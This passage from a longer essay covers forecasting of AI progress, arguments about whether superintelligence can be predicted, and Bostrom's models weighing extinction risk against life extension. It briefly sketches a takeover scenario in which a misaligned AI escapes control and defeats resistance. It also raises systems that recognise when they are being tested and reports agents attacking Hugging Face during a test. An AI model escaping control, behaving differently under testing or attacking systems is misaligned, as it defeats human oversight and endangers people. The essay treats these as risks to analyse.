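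AI researchers made a similar mistake. In 2023 they expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, which put the mathematics after 2043. The Los Angeles Times reported that by September 2026 people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. The researchers' date for machines that can do every task has also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If forecasters can tell that their next revision will probably move the date earlier again, they should move it earlier now.

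Forecasters have also often expected AI to advance faster than it did. Good's deadline for superintelligence and the thirty years Vinge gave it both passed without one, and Hinton was too early in predicting that AI would outperform radiologists.

Kurzweil has the longest list of predictions, and he rates their accuracy higher than outside graders do. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and they judged fewer than half to be true or mostly true. One mistake was his prediction that people would dictate most text to computers by then. The volunteers who graded his predictions for 2019 were harsher, calling more than half of them false. But in 1999 he also predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029,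 which many researchers considered far too early. That date looks much more reasonable now, so he made a good guess about the larger trend despite his poor record on everyday gadgets.

### Why short-term accuracy says little about extinction

The specialists had given the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had (8.6% against 2.3%), so it should make us trust them more about what AI will soon be able to do. It is much weaker evidence that they are right about extinction. Someone can know how quickly AI is learning mathematics without knowing whether a superintelligence would spare people or how governments would react to an alarming accident. Faster progress could raise or lower the risk, because it leaves people less time to prepare but might also give them AI systems that help with alignment.

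Forecasters also can't practise predicting human extinction, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. A weather forecaster can give a 3% chance of rain on hundreds of days and then count how often it rained. If humanity is still here in 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.62% chance and the AI specialists 97%, so the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

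Bolder predictions are easier to test. Suppose someone thinks Williams's estimate of a 70% chance of extinction within three years and a rival estimate of 1% are equally likely to be right. If three years pass without regulation, a slowdown or extinction, the chance that Williams's figure was right falls from 50% to about 23%. An estimate of 5% with no time limit can't be tested this way.

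## Why none of these futures can be predicted with confidence

The main obstacle to predicting life after superintelligence may be that the outcome depends on a few facts nobody knows yet, such as how fast AI can improve itself. Modest differences in those facts could lead to very different futures. Forecasters might get better at predicting AI with practice, though some writers argue that nobody could ever predict life after superintelligence. Their arguments show only that people can't know certain details in advance.

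### Whether a lesser mind can understand a greater one

Vinge, a novelist, wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to describe future technology realistically, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations soon led to minds far greater than their own, whose thoughts they could not have and therefore could not write down.

Vinge's argument also applies to forecasters. To predict what someone will do, we have to work out what she will think of, and we can't do that if her thoughts are beyond us. So we can't predict events once greater minds drive them. Vinge compares the change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection changes them, while people can test plans in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A deer could not have foreseen a motorway through the valley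 where its ancestors had lived for 10,000 years.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated this claim with Vinge on an email list. Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict people in a limited way. A butterfly doesn't understand humans, but it avoids large animals, which is sensible because some humans try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside people for thousands of years. Finney concluded that we might predict simple things about a superintelligence even if we couldn't follow its thoughts.

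But he chose insects that have done well. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on San Francisco's sand dunes, presumably avoided hands as well as any other butterfly. It died out in the 1940s because people built a city on the dunes. Its instincts protected it from dangers its ancestors had met, but not from this new one. People could likewise predict a good deal about a superintelligence and still miss the danger that kills them.

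In the same exchange, Vinge weakened his claim, saying only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He added that he enjoyed speculating about what came next, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. His 1993 essay speculates at length, including about minds that merge, split and share thoughts much faster than speech allows. The weaker claim is easier to accept. It rules out a confident account of what a superintelligence would invent or how it would organise society, but allows cruder predictions.

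Another participant, Michael Lorrey, compared the singularity to a horizon. As people improved their own minds they would see further, so they would never reach a point where nothing made sense. Vinge agreed that someone who had become superhuman might see it that way, but he compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, which is too great a change to describe as moving to a new place. Lorrey's idea is more useful for the next few years than for the distant future. People in 2026 can study AI systems that do research and break into computers, which Vinge could only imagine in 1993, so they have a better chance of predicting 2030 than he had.

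### Predicting the winner without the moves

In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky distinguished predicting a clever agent's actions from predicting their outcome. A weak chess player facing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, can't predict his moves, because if she could, she could make them herself and play as well as he does. But she can confidently predict that he will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport through a strange city can't predict each turn, but she expects to get there.

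Yudkowsky then replaces Kasparov with a computer. On each turn, the weak player estimates the probability of each move Kasparov might make, perhaps 40% for an obvious capture and 1% for giving away his queen, and the computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. Her predictions for each move are the same as they would be against Kasparov, but she expects to beat the computer. She would be delighted if it gave away its queen, but would look for a trap if Kasparov did the same. Intelligent behaviour is therefore unpredictable in a different way from random behaviour, because a surprising move by an intelligent player makes the final result more certain.

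The prediction that Kasparov will win a chess game assumes that he wants to win. If he were letting a child beat him, the sensible forecast would be that he loses. Similarly, someone could be 99% sure that a superintelligence would get whatever it wanted, yet give humanity only about a 50% chance of survival because she thought there was only a 50% chance that it wanted people alive.

Chess has fixed rules and only three possible results. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a strong chess program can surprise a novice endlessly on the board, but the novice knows it won't reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence connected to the world would not be confined in this way. It might also use facts that people haven't discovered. A tenth-century general who captured plans for a radio transmitter would not have recognised them as a way to win a war.

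*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Bostrom's more hopeful suggestion that, because a superintelligence could make the world fit its values, we might predict the future by working out the values of the people who build it. This works only if the builders succeed in giving the system their values, which is the main point in dispute. Successful alignment would therefore make the future more predictable as well as safer. Even then, people might know the system's aim without knowing the result. If the builders wanted to maximize pleasure in the universe, nobody today could say what arrangement of matter would do so.

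### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions. He argues that if a person could accurately predict them, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

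The proof shows only that a person can't predict every decision a superintelligence makes. It doesn't rule out predicting some of them, just as someone who isn't a grandmaster can predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal. If a superintelligence made 1,000 decisions a day, the proof would be compatible with a person predicting 990 of them and failing on the other ten. Those ten might be the important ones, but the proof doesn't show that they would be.

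A chess beginner can predict a program's moves, without understanding them, by running another copy of it. People might similarly use one AI system to predict another, but they would have to trust the first one.

Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and allows that people could do better than random guessing. He also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers don't need a method that works for every program, and they can easily show that a particular three-line program prints "hello" and stops.

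Large-scale behaviour can also be predictable when the details are not. Nobody can follow every molecule in a kettle, for example, but everyone knows that the water will boil. Yampolskiy describes research by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple simulated systems whose exact behaviour nobody can work out without running them step by step. The researchers could still predict some of these systems at a coarser level.

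Yampolskiy concludes that people can never make AI 100% safe but can make it safer. The first claim doesn't quite follow, because engineers can sometimes guarantee a result without predicting the steps. A lift that can't move while its doors are open is safe in that respect, whichever buttons people press. Nobody knows how to give a similar guarantee for a superintelligence, which might find a way around the mechanism, but Yampolskiy's proof doesn't show that such a guarantee is impossible.

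### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that we can't predict by scientific methods what we will come to know. He concluded that we can't predict the future course of history. For instance, if a physicist in 1900 had predicted the whole theory of general relativity, people would have had the theory in 1900.

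Superintelligence makes Popper's argument more important because far more would depend on new discoveries. But people can often predict that someone will discover something without knowing what it will be. A patient can reasonably expect better cancer drugs by 2040 without knowing their formulas. Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He was arguing against people who claimed they could predict the course of history as a whole.

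The argument does rule out confidence about dangers that depend on unknown science. Nielsen's example is Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought would do nothing contributed a great deal of energy. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that such an explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

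Nielsen worries that there may be "recipes for ruin", weapons so cheap and simple that almost anyone could use them to end humanity. He thinks a superintelligence would very likely find some. If he is right, even an aligned system could lead to disaster by making discoveries faster than people could defend against them. Others find the idea implausible, and nobody can safely settle the question by searching for such a recipe, because finding one would create the danger.

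### Why detailed stories seem likelier than they are

People who describe life after superintelligence usually tell a story, and a good story can make an unlikely future seem probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave a higher estimate, 0.47% against 0.14%, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

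One hopeful scenario has six steps: somebody builds a superintelligence, it is aligned, it finds a drug that stops ageing, trials confirm that the drug works, factories make enough for everyone, and governments pay for it. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. With ten such steps, the chance would be about 11%. For the six-step scenario to be 80% likely, each step would need a chance of a little over 96%.

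A six-step story about extinction has the same problem. In this story, somebody builds a superintelligence, its aims are wrong, nobody notices, it escapes control, it defeats all resistance, and it has no reason to spare anyone. If each step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story is also about 26% likely. So a reader who finds every step convincing may still have good reason to bet against the story.

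### When many routes lead to the same outcome

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of one particular story, but the same outcome could happen in other ways. If four independent six-step stories each had a 26% chance of ending in extinction, the chance that at least one would come true would be 1 − 0.74⁴, or about 70%. The stories wouldn't be fully independent if all four began with somebody building a superintelligence. Counting that step only once lowers the total to about 64%, which is still more than twice the chance of any single story.

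Commenters objected that Carlsmith's six premises describe only one route to catastrophe, so their combined probability may understate the risk. The same objection applies to estimates of good outcomes. If one approach to Alzheimer's disease fails, another may succeed, so the chance that researchers eventually find a treatment can be much higher than the chance that any single drug works.

Optimists and pessimists can both get the answer they expect by multiplying probabilities. An optimist multiplies the probabilities of everything that must go wrong before humanity dies out and gets a small number, and a pessimist does the same with everything that must go right for humanity to flourish. Each assumes that the outcome they expect can happen in many ways, while the other outcome requires a single chain of events.

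We can check a list of the steps an outcome requires by asking whether the outcome would fail without each one. Takeover by a superintelligence requires somebody to build one, but it doesn't require the AI to escape from a laboratory in California, because it could escape from one in Beijing. The probabilities of all the possible futures must also add up to 100%. Someone who gives 26% to universal cures and 26% to extinction has 48% left for everything else, including a long life under machines that people don't control.

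### How much the unknown inputs matter

Suppose two people agree that extinction through AI takeover requires a misaligned superintelligence, a successful takeover, and a takeover that kills everyone. The first person puts these at 10%, 10% and 25%, which gives 0.25%. The second puts them at 70%, 80% and 90%, which gives about 50%. Their answers differ by a factor of about 200, though no single input differs by more than a factor of eight. Differences like these make the wide range of survey results less surprising.

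The aims of the first superintelligent systems matter most if one system or its owner gains decisive power. If many independent systems compete, their aims may matter less, because competition limits what each can do. For example, the owner of the only AI doctor could charge patients nothing or take everything they had, depending on the owner's character, but fifty rival owners would have to charge close to their costs. The number of actors therefore affects both what happens and which kind of evidence would help us predict it.

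People also react to forecasts, which can make the forecasts wrong. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe would be 40% if nobody worried, and governments take precautions that cut it by 5 points for every 10 points of risk that experts announce. If the experts announce 40%, the real risk falls to 20%. If they then announce 20%, governments relax and the risk rises to 30%. Only a forecast of about 27% would be accurate. To find that number, the experts would have to know exactly how governments would respond. A warning could instead raise the risk by making countries race to build superintelligence first.

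### The dispute over how fast AI can improve itself

The speed of self-improvement affects all the other inputs, since it determines how long developers have to correct an AI's aims and how long rivals have to catch up. People disagreed about it in the 1998 discussion much as they do now. Yudkowsky had described a loop in which computers as capable as human researchers double their own speed, taking half as long each time, until the speed becomes infinite. Hanson objected that more research effort had not worked that way before, and he wouldn't expect computer hardware to improve twice as fast if the number of people designing it doubled next year.

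In the exchange among Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argued that such a loop already existed, because engineers used chips to design faster chips, then used those to design even faster ones. He saw no reason why the next step would be explosive rather than exponential. Finney had earlier told Hanson that computers might not yet be powerful enough to speed up progress noticeably. Yudkowsky said his loop was an illustration and not a technical argument, but he expected a singularity within an hour to a year of the first AI with superhuman scientific ability.

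Vinge thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software.

The evidence is better now because AI systems do research themselves instead of only helping to lay out chips. But people still can't measure the strength of the feedback loop precisely enough to predict its outcome with confidence. Suppose each gain in AI's ability leads to a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − *r*) times the first.

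| Size of each further gain (*r*) | Total gain, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 100 times |
| 1 or more | No limit until something else runs short |

Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so he could be wrong by a factor of two and still expect little extra progress. A small error matters much more when *r* is near 1. A researcher who measured *r* as 0.9, give or take 0.1, would have to allow for anything from a fivefold gain to an explosion. The value of *r* could also change over time, rising as AI takes over more of the work or falling as the easy improvements run out.

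In September 2026, Hinton, Clark and their co-authors estimated a tenfold acceleration if no obstacles slow it, and they don't claim to know whether any will. METR's measurement of Anthropic's recent speed-up is uncertain, and it can't show whether the speed-up will last for ten years.

Hanson's forecasts show how much one assumption can matter. In 1998 he calculated that even an economy dominated by computers might double only about every two years. In *The Age of Em*, where factories can produce workers as well as machines, the economy doubles every few weeks.

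### What people can still know

Physics rules out some futures. Light takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so a superintelligence on Earth would wait at least six minutes for an answer from a machine there. Chemists know enough about atoms to be confident that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. Yampolskiy also repeats the argument that if faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why no older civilisation has reached us. On this argument, the absence of aliens is weak evidence that even a superintelligence couldn't travel faster than light.

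These physical limits don't settle most of the disagreement, because universal health and human extinction are both physically possible. They are more useful for conditional predictions. For example, if industry on Earth released as much heat as half the sunlight the planet absorbs, people couldn't live in most places, whatever anybody wanted. But relying too much on such calculations is risky. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb knew the laws of physics and still overlooked an important reaction.

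Economists can also point to past patterns. Hanson argued in the email debate that people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the time society needs to absorb changes has long limited growth. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for slow change. This pattern is a good guide as long as people are the ones who have to adapt, but it may fail if AI systems run companies that buy mainly from other AI systems.

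Yudkowsky made fun of this sort of confidence, including his own, in a parody of the Bible he sent to the list. In it, each expert sees the singularity in terms of his own field. The mathematician finds it unknowable, the economist expects a rapid but knowable revolution, and the "cognitive engineer" Yudkowsky decides that intelligence is the source of all power. He wrote that "the whole truth was known to none", and ended with the experts still debating.

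If instrumental convergence holds, people could make predictions about a superintelligence without knowing its final goals. Similarly, someone who found an alien machine full of power cables could guess that it was meant to move energy without knowing what the energy was for. How well such guesses would work for a superintelligence depends on whether Gallow or the defenders of instrumental convergence are right.

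The distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. In Bostrom's example, it is hard to predict where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to predict that they will have arrived after five. He thinks it is easier to predict what technology will eventually make possible than how people will use it. So if research continues for long enough, we can be more confident that somebody will learn to slow ageing than that everyone will get the treatment.

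### Why unpredictable outcomes are not equally likely

At the end of the 1998 debate, Mitchell Porter announced that he had listed the possible outcomes of the singularity and flipped a coin to discover which would happen. A coin flip gives two outcomes the same chance, but not knowing which of two things will happen is no reason to treat them as equally likely. A doctor can't predict whether a healthy 50-year-old will have a heart attack this year, but 50% would be far too high an estimate.

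Treating all outcomes as equally likely also gives contradictory answers, depending on how we divide the future. If the two possibilities are extinction and survival, extinction gets 50%. Humans die out in three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, so if we use those instead, extinction gets 25%. If we then split his "Conquerors" scenario into four, according to whether the AI uses a virus, drones, starvation or heat, six of the fifteen scenarios end in extinction and its chance rises to 40%, even though we have learned nothing new about AI.

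It is a mistake to treat an unpredictable danger as if its chance were zero. Bostrom reports that Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued that preparing for the future doesn't require accurate prediction, only things like knowledge, attention to the present and resilient institutions. He replied that each of these relies on prediction. To build a resilient institution, for example, people have to predict what it will need to withstand. In his view, people have some ability to predict if they can rule out even one scenario or have grounds to call one set of probabilities less reasonable than another.

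Giving a range can be more honest than giving a single number, and still be useful. Someone who puts the chance of extinction between 2% and 30% can't say what will happen, but she has good reason to reject plans that make sense only if the chance is zero, or only if extinction is nearly certain.

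## How much risk of extinction the hoped-for benefits would justify

Someone who puts the chance of extinction between 2% and 30% still has to decide whether cured disease and a much longer life would be worth that risk. Bostrom makes the most explicit attempt to weigh the two in his 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that people alive today might gain by accepting a large risk of extinction, which surprised many readers because he had warned about human extinction for more than twenty years.

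Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a man who puts down the revolver is safe, whereas a patient who refuses the operation dies of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless somebody learns to stop ageing. He takes a person-affecting view throughout, so he doesn't count people who might never be born.

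### Launch now or never

In the first model, the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes an average of 1,400 more years, based on a healthy 20-year-old's death rate. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. That is more than the 40 years without superintelligence as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

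The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, launching would raise life expectancy only if (1 − *x*) × 60 were more than 40, so the risk would have to be below 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to 67%.

Neither limit is a risk anyone should aim for. In this model, launching at a 96% risk is still better than never launching, but waiting a few years for a safer system might be far better than either.

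### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Each year in the second model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying, and safety research cuts the risk from AI by a fixed percentage.

Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 50% risk of extinction, and that risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting the first year cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, to 45%, while 2.5% of people die, so it is worth waiting. Once the risk reaches 20%, another year cuts it by only 2 points, while 2.5% of people still die. Four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the deaths cancel out the benefit of the lower risk.

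By the exact formula, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch (1/40 and 1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year). That gives a risk of 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years to reach. By then 21% of people would have died, but someone alive today would have a 64% chance of living to benefit (0.79 × 0.81), compared with 50% if the launch were immediate.

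At the same rate of progress, Bostrom finds that the best delay is 13.8 years for an initial risk of 80%, eight months for 20% and no delay for 5%. The best launch date is earlier if progress is very fast or very slow. If the risk halves every year, a delay of 3.9 years is enough for an initial risk of 50%. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur while people wait.

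The 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom uses 2.5% because a constant rate of that size gives an average of 40 more years of life, but real death rates are low in youth and rise steeply in old age. At 0.8%, the same formula gives a delay of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The right delay would be somewhat shorter than 20 years, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged.

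### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three refinements. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. He gives the delays himself, and the percentages follow from his formulas.

| Assumption added | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay if the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth a year | Risk left at launch |
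|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Each extra year is worth less than the last | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting makes the largest difference to the first column. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already have are worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much. The 97% limit therefore holds only for someone who values a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year.

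The better life would be after superintelligence, the earlier it makes sense to launch it, but only up to a point. Once the benefits are large enough, making them a thousand times larger hardly changes the best launch date, because the choice then depends on people's chances of surviving to enjoy them.

The last refinement favours waiting. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so extra years must be worth less to them than the years they already expect. Bostrom takes the size of this effect from studies in health economics, but with his value a person would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double her remaining life, which seems high. On the same type of curve, someone who would accept only a 10% risk for a doubling would accept about 42% for a life 35 times as long.

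### A pause once AGI exists

The calculations so far assume that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers have built AGI and before they release it, because they could then study the actual system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year for five years, to 30%. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the following year. The best plan in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 15%, because progress then slows again and a longer pause isn't worth it.

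If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it at once and then pause for about four years before launching it, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch two years sooner than under the first plan, though at a risk of nearly 20%.

The advice to build AGI quickly and then pause before launch assumes that safety research would advance rapidly during the pause and that the danger begins at launch. Nobody has measured this burst of progress, and it would be smaller if the system could tell when people were testing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so a company that paused after building AGI might already be running a dangerous system. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks the same reasoning applies to a gradual release.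 That reasoning is weaker if the system is dangerous during the pause.

He also models safety tests. A system with a risk of 80% fails a test 80% of the time, and one with a risk of 10% fails 10% of the time. If the two are equally likely at first, a single pass raises the chance that the system is the safer one from 50% to 82%. The same test hardly separates a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since both systems usually pass. Tests help if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, because developers can then launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures.

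Medical progress without superintelligence would favour a much longer wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will be cut by 90% within five years. They could then postpone superintelligence for 50 years with a lower risk of dying than they would face in ten years at today's death rates.

### Who gains from an early launch

If superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, launching it would raise the life expectancy of a 90-year-old with four years left at any extinction risk below 83% (1 − 4/24). For a 20-year-old with 60 years left, the risk would have to be below 25% (1 − 60/80). People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose. If governments give extra weight to the worst off, in line with many theories of justice, the best launch date is earlier.

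If a life is full at about 70, as one view of ageing holds, less risk would be justified, because the old have little to gain from superintelligence and the young could lose the years they are owed. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people may tire of life at 80 mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their answers are good evidence that old people value their lives, but also a reason to doubt that they would risk them.

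### Leaving out future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it infuriating that Bostrom postponed considering these people to future work that might come too late. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic compared the person-affecting view to not caring how many others die as long as one survives. The critic added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked humanity's survival on faint hopes of immortality.

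Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend much less on storing nuclear waste safely than on services for people today. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction.

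The critic is right that even limited concern for humanity's survival lowers the risk a person would accept. Suppose a woman values humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of her own life, and thinks humanity would survive without superintelligence. In the first model, the highest risk she would accept falls from 97% to 49% (1,360/2,800). If she values humanity's survival a hundred times as much as those 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 1%.

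### Whether aligned superintelligence would deliver long life

These models weigh the risk that everyone dies, and assume that everyone who survives gets the long life. Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents or make uploading possible. But a superintelligence might fail to stop ageing, or its owners might keep the treatment for themselves.

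Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch gives people 1,400 years, and otherwise they get the usual 40. The average is then 176 years, so launching raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 77%. If future years are discounted at 3%, that limit drops to about 7%. Given such doubts about life extension, Bostrom's conclusion holds only if people care a great deal about the distant future of their own lives, or expect life to become much better as well as longer.

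The models also leave out anything worse than death. Anyone who thinks a badly aligned superintelligence might keep people alive in misery should accept a lower risk than any of these figures.

### Consent

Häggström thinks most people would find the gamble absurd. He expects that if they were asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would respond with ridicule rather than a figure such as 95%, 20% or even 1%. Kulveit argued on LessWrong that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them.

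Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He also suggested that AI could help people understand the world better. These replies address the particular examples, but not the position of someone who refuses to bet her life whatever the odds.

A heart patient can decline surgery, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that killed everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to the risk, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom replied that studying the consequences of a choice doesn't settle who should make it, and that the decision will probably not be made in the fairest way. That is a good defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't give any company the right to act on it. Häggström worries that Amodei might read the paper as encouragement.

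### The view that counts everyone who could ever live

Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" that every year of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible happy lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, so losing a few million of those years matters less than a small chance of losing them all. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

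The delay can't be that long if other dangers might destroy humanity first. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk?* gives the general rule that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks. Suppose nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers have a combined 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and a successful superintelligence would end those dangers. If the risk from AI is again 50% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity has the best chance of surviving if it waits about 38 years, when the risk from AI will be just under 1%. If the other dangers add up to 1% a year, the best delay is about 17 years.

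At Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, 61% of the people alive today would die during those 38 years. That is far too many on the person-affecting view, but on the other view their deaths matter little compared with the people who could live later. Häggström, who cares about future generations, is uneasy about taking either calculation literally. In 2016 he objected to Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than 100 million lives.

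### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should take to get richer. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year people use it. The best time to stop using it depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people as they get richer.

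Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and that a year of life at today's income is worth 6 points. If each doubling of income adds the same number of points, with a 10% rise adding about 0.1, people should use AI for 40 years and then stop. They would end up 55 times as rich, with a year of life worth 10 points, but would have taken a 33% risk of extinction. If instead the value of a year can never rise above 7 points, however rich people become, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total extinction risk of about 4%.

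Jones finds that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. People can tire of having more things sooner than they tire of being alive, so curing disease is a much better reason to accept that risk than material abundance, at least for people in countries that are already rich.

### The dispute over slowing down in 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced scientists. In Bostrom's models, their high estimate of the risk doesn't by itself justify an indefinite ban. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in his simple model is 15.9 years. To justify an indefinite ban, they would also need to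 argue that safety research will progress very slowly, or that future generations count.

Bostrom thinks a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. AI work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A short moratorium could also become permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so the pause would be short. The United States and China might instead agree to stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

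Amodei has moved closer to this position. Häggström criticised Amodei's January 2026 essay for insisting that developers had to keep pushing ahead, but in a September essay Amodei sought an extra year or two. The pause in Bostrom's scenario is about as long, at 1.3 years, though Bostrom would save it for when AGI exists. OpenAI recently stopped training its most capable models, but it is the only company pausing, and its rivals can use the time to catch up.

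A simple count of lives gives a rough test of Amodei's request. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay who could otherwise have been saved. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about 82 million existing people on average. So even if we ignore future generations, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, and a two-year pause if it lowers the risk by more than 1.5. Research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year would justify a one-year pause if the risk starts at 20%, because it removes 2 points in the first year, but not if the risk starts at 2%, because it then removes only 0.2.
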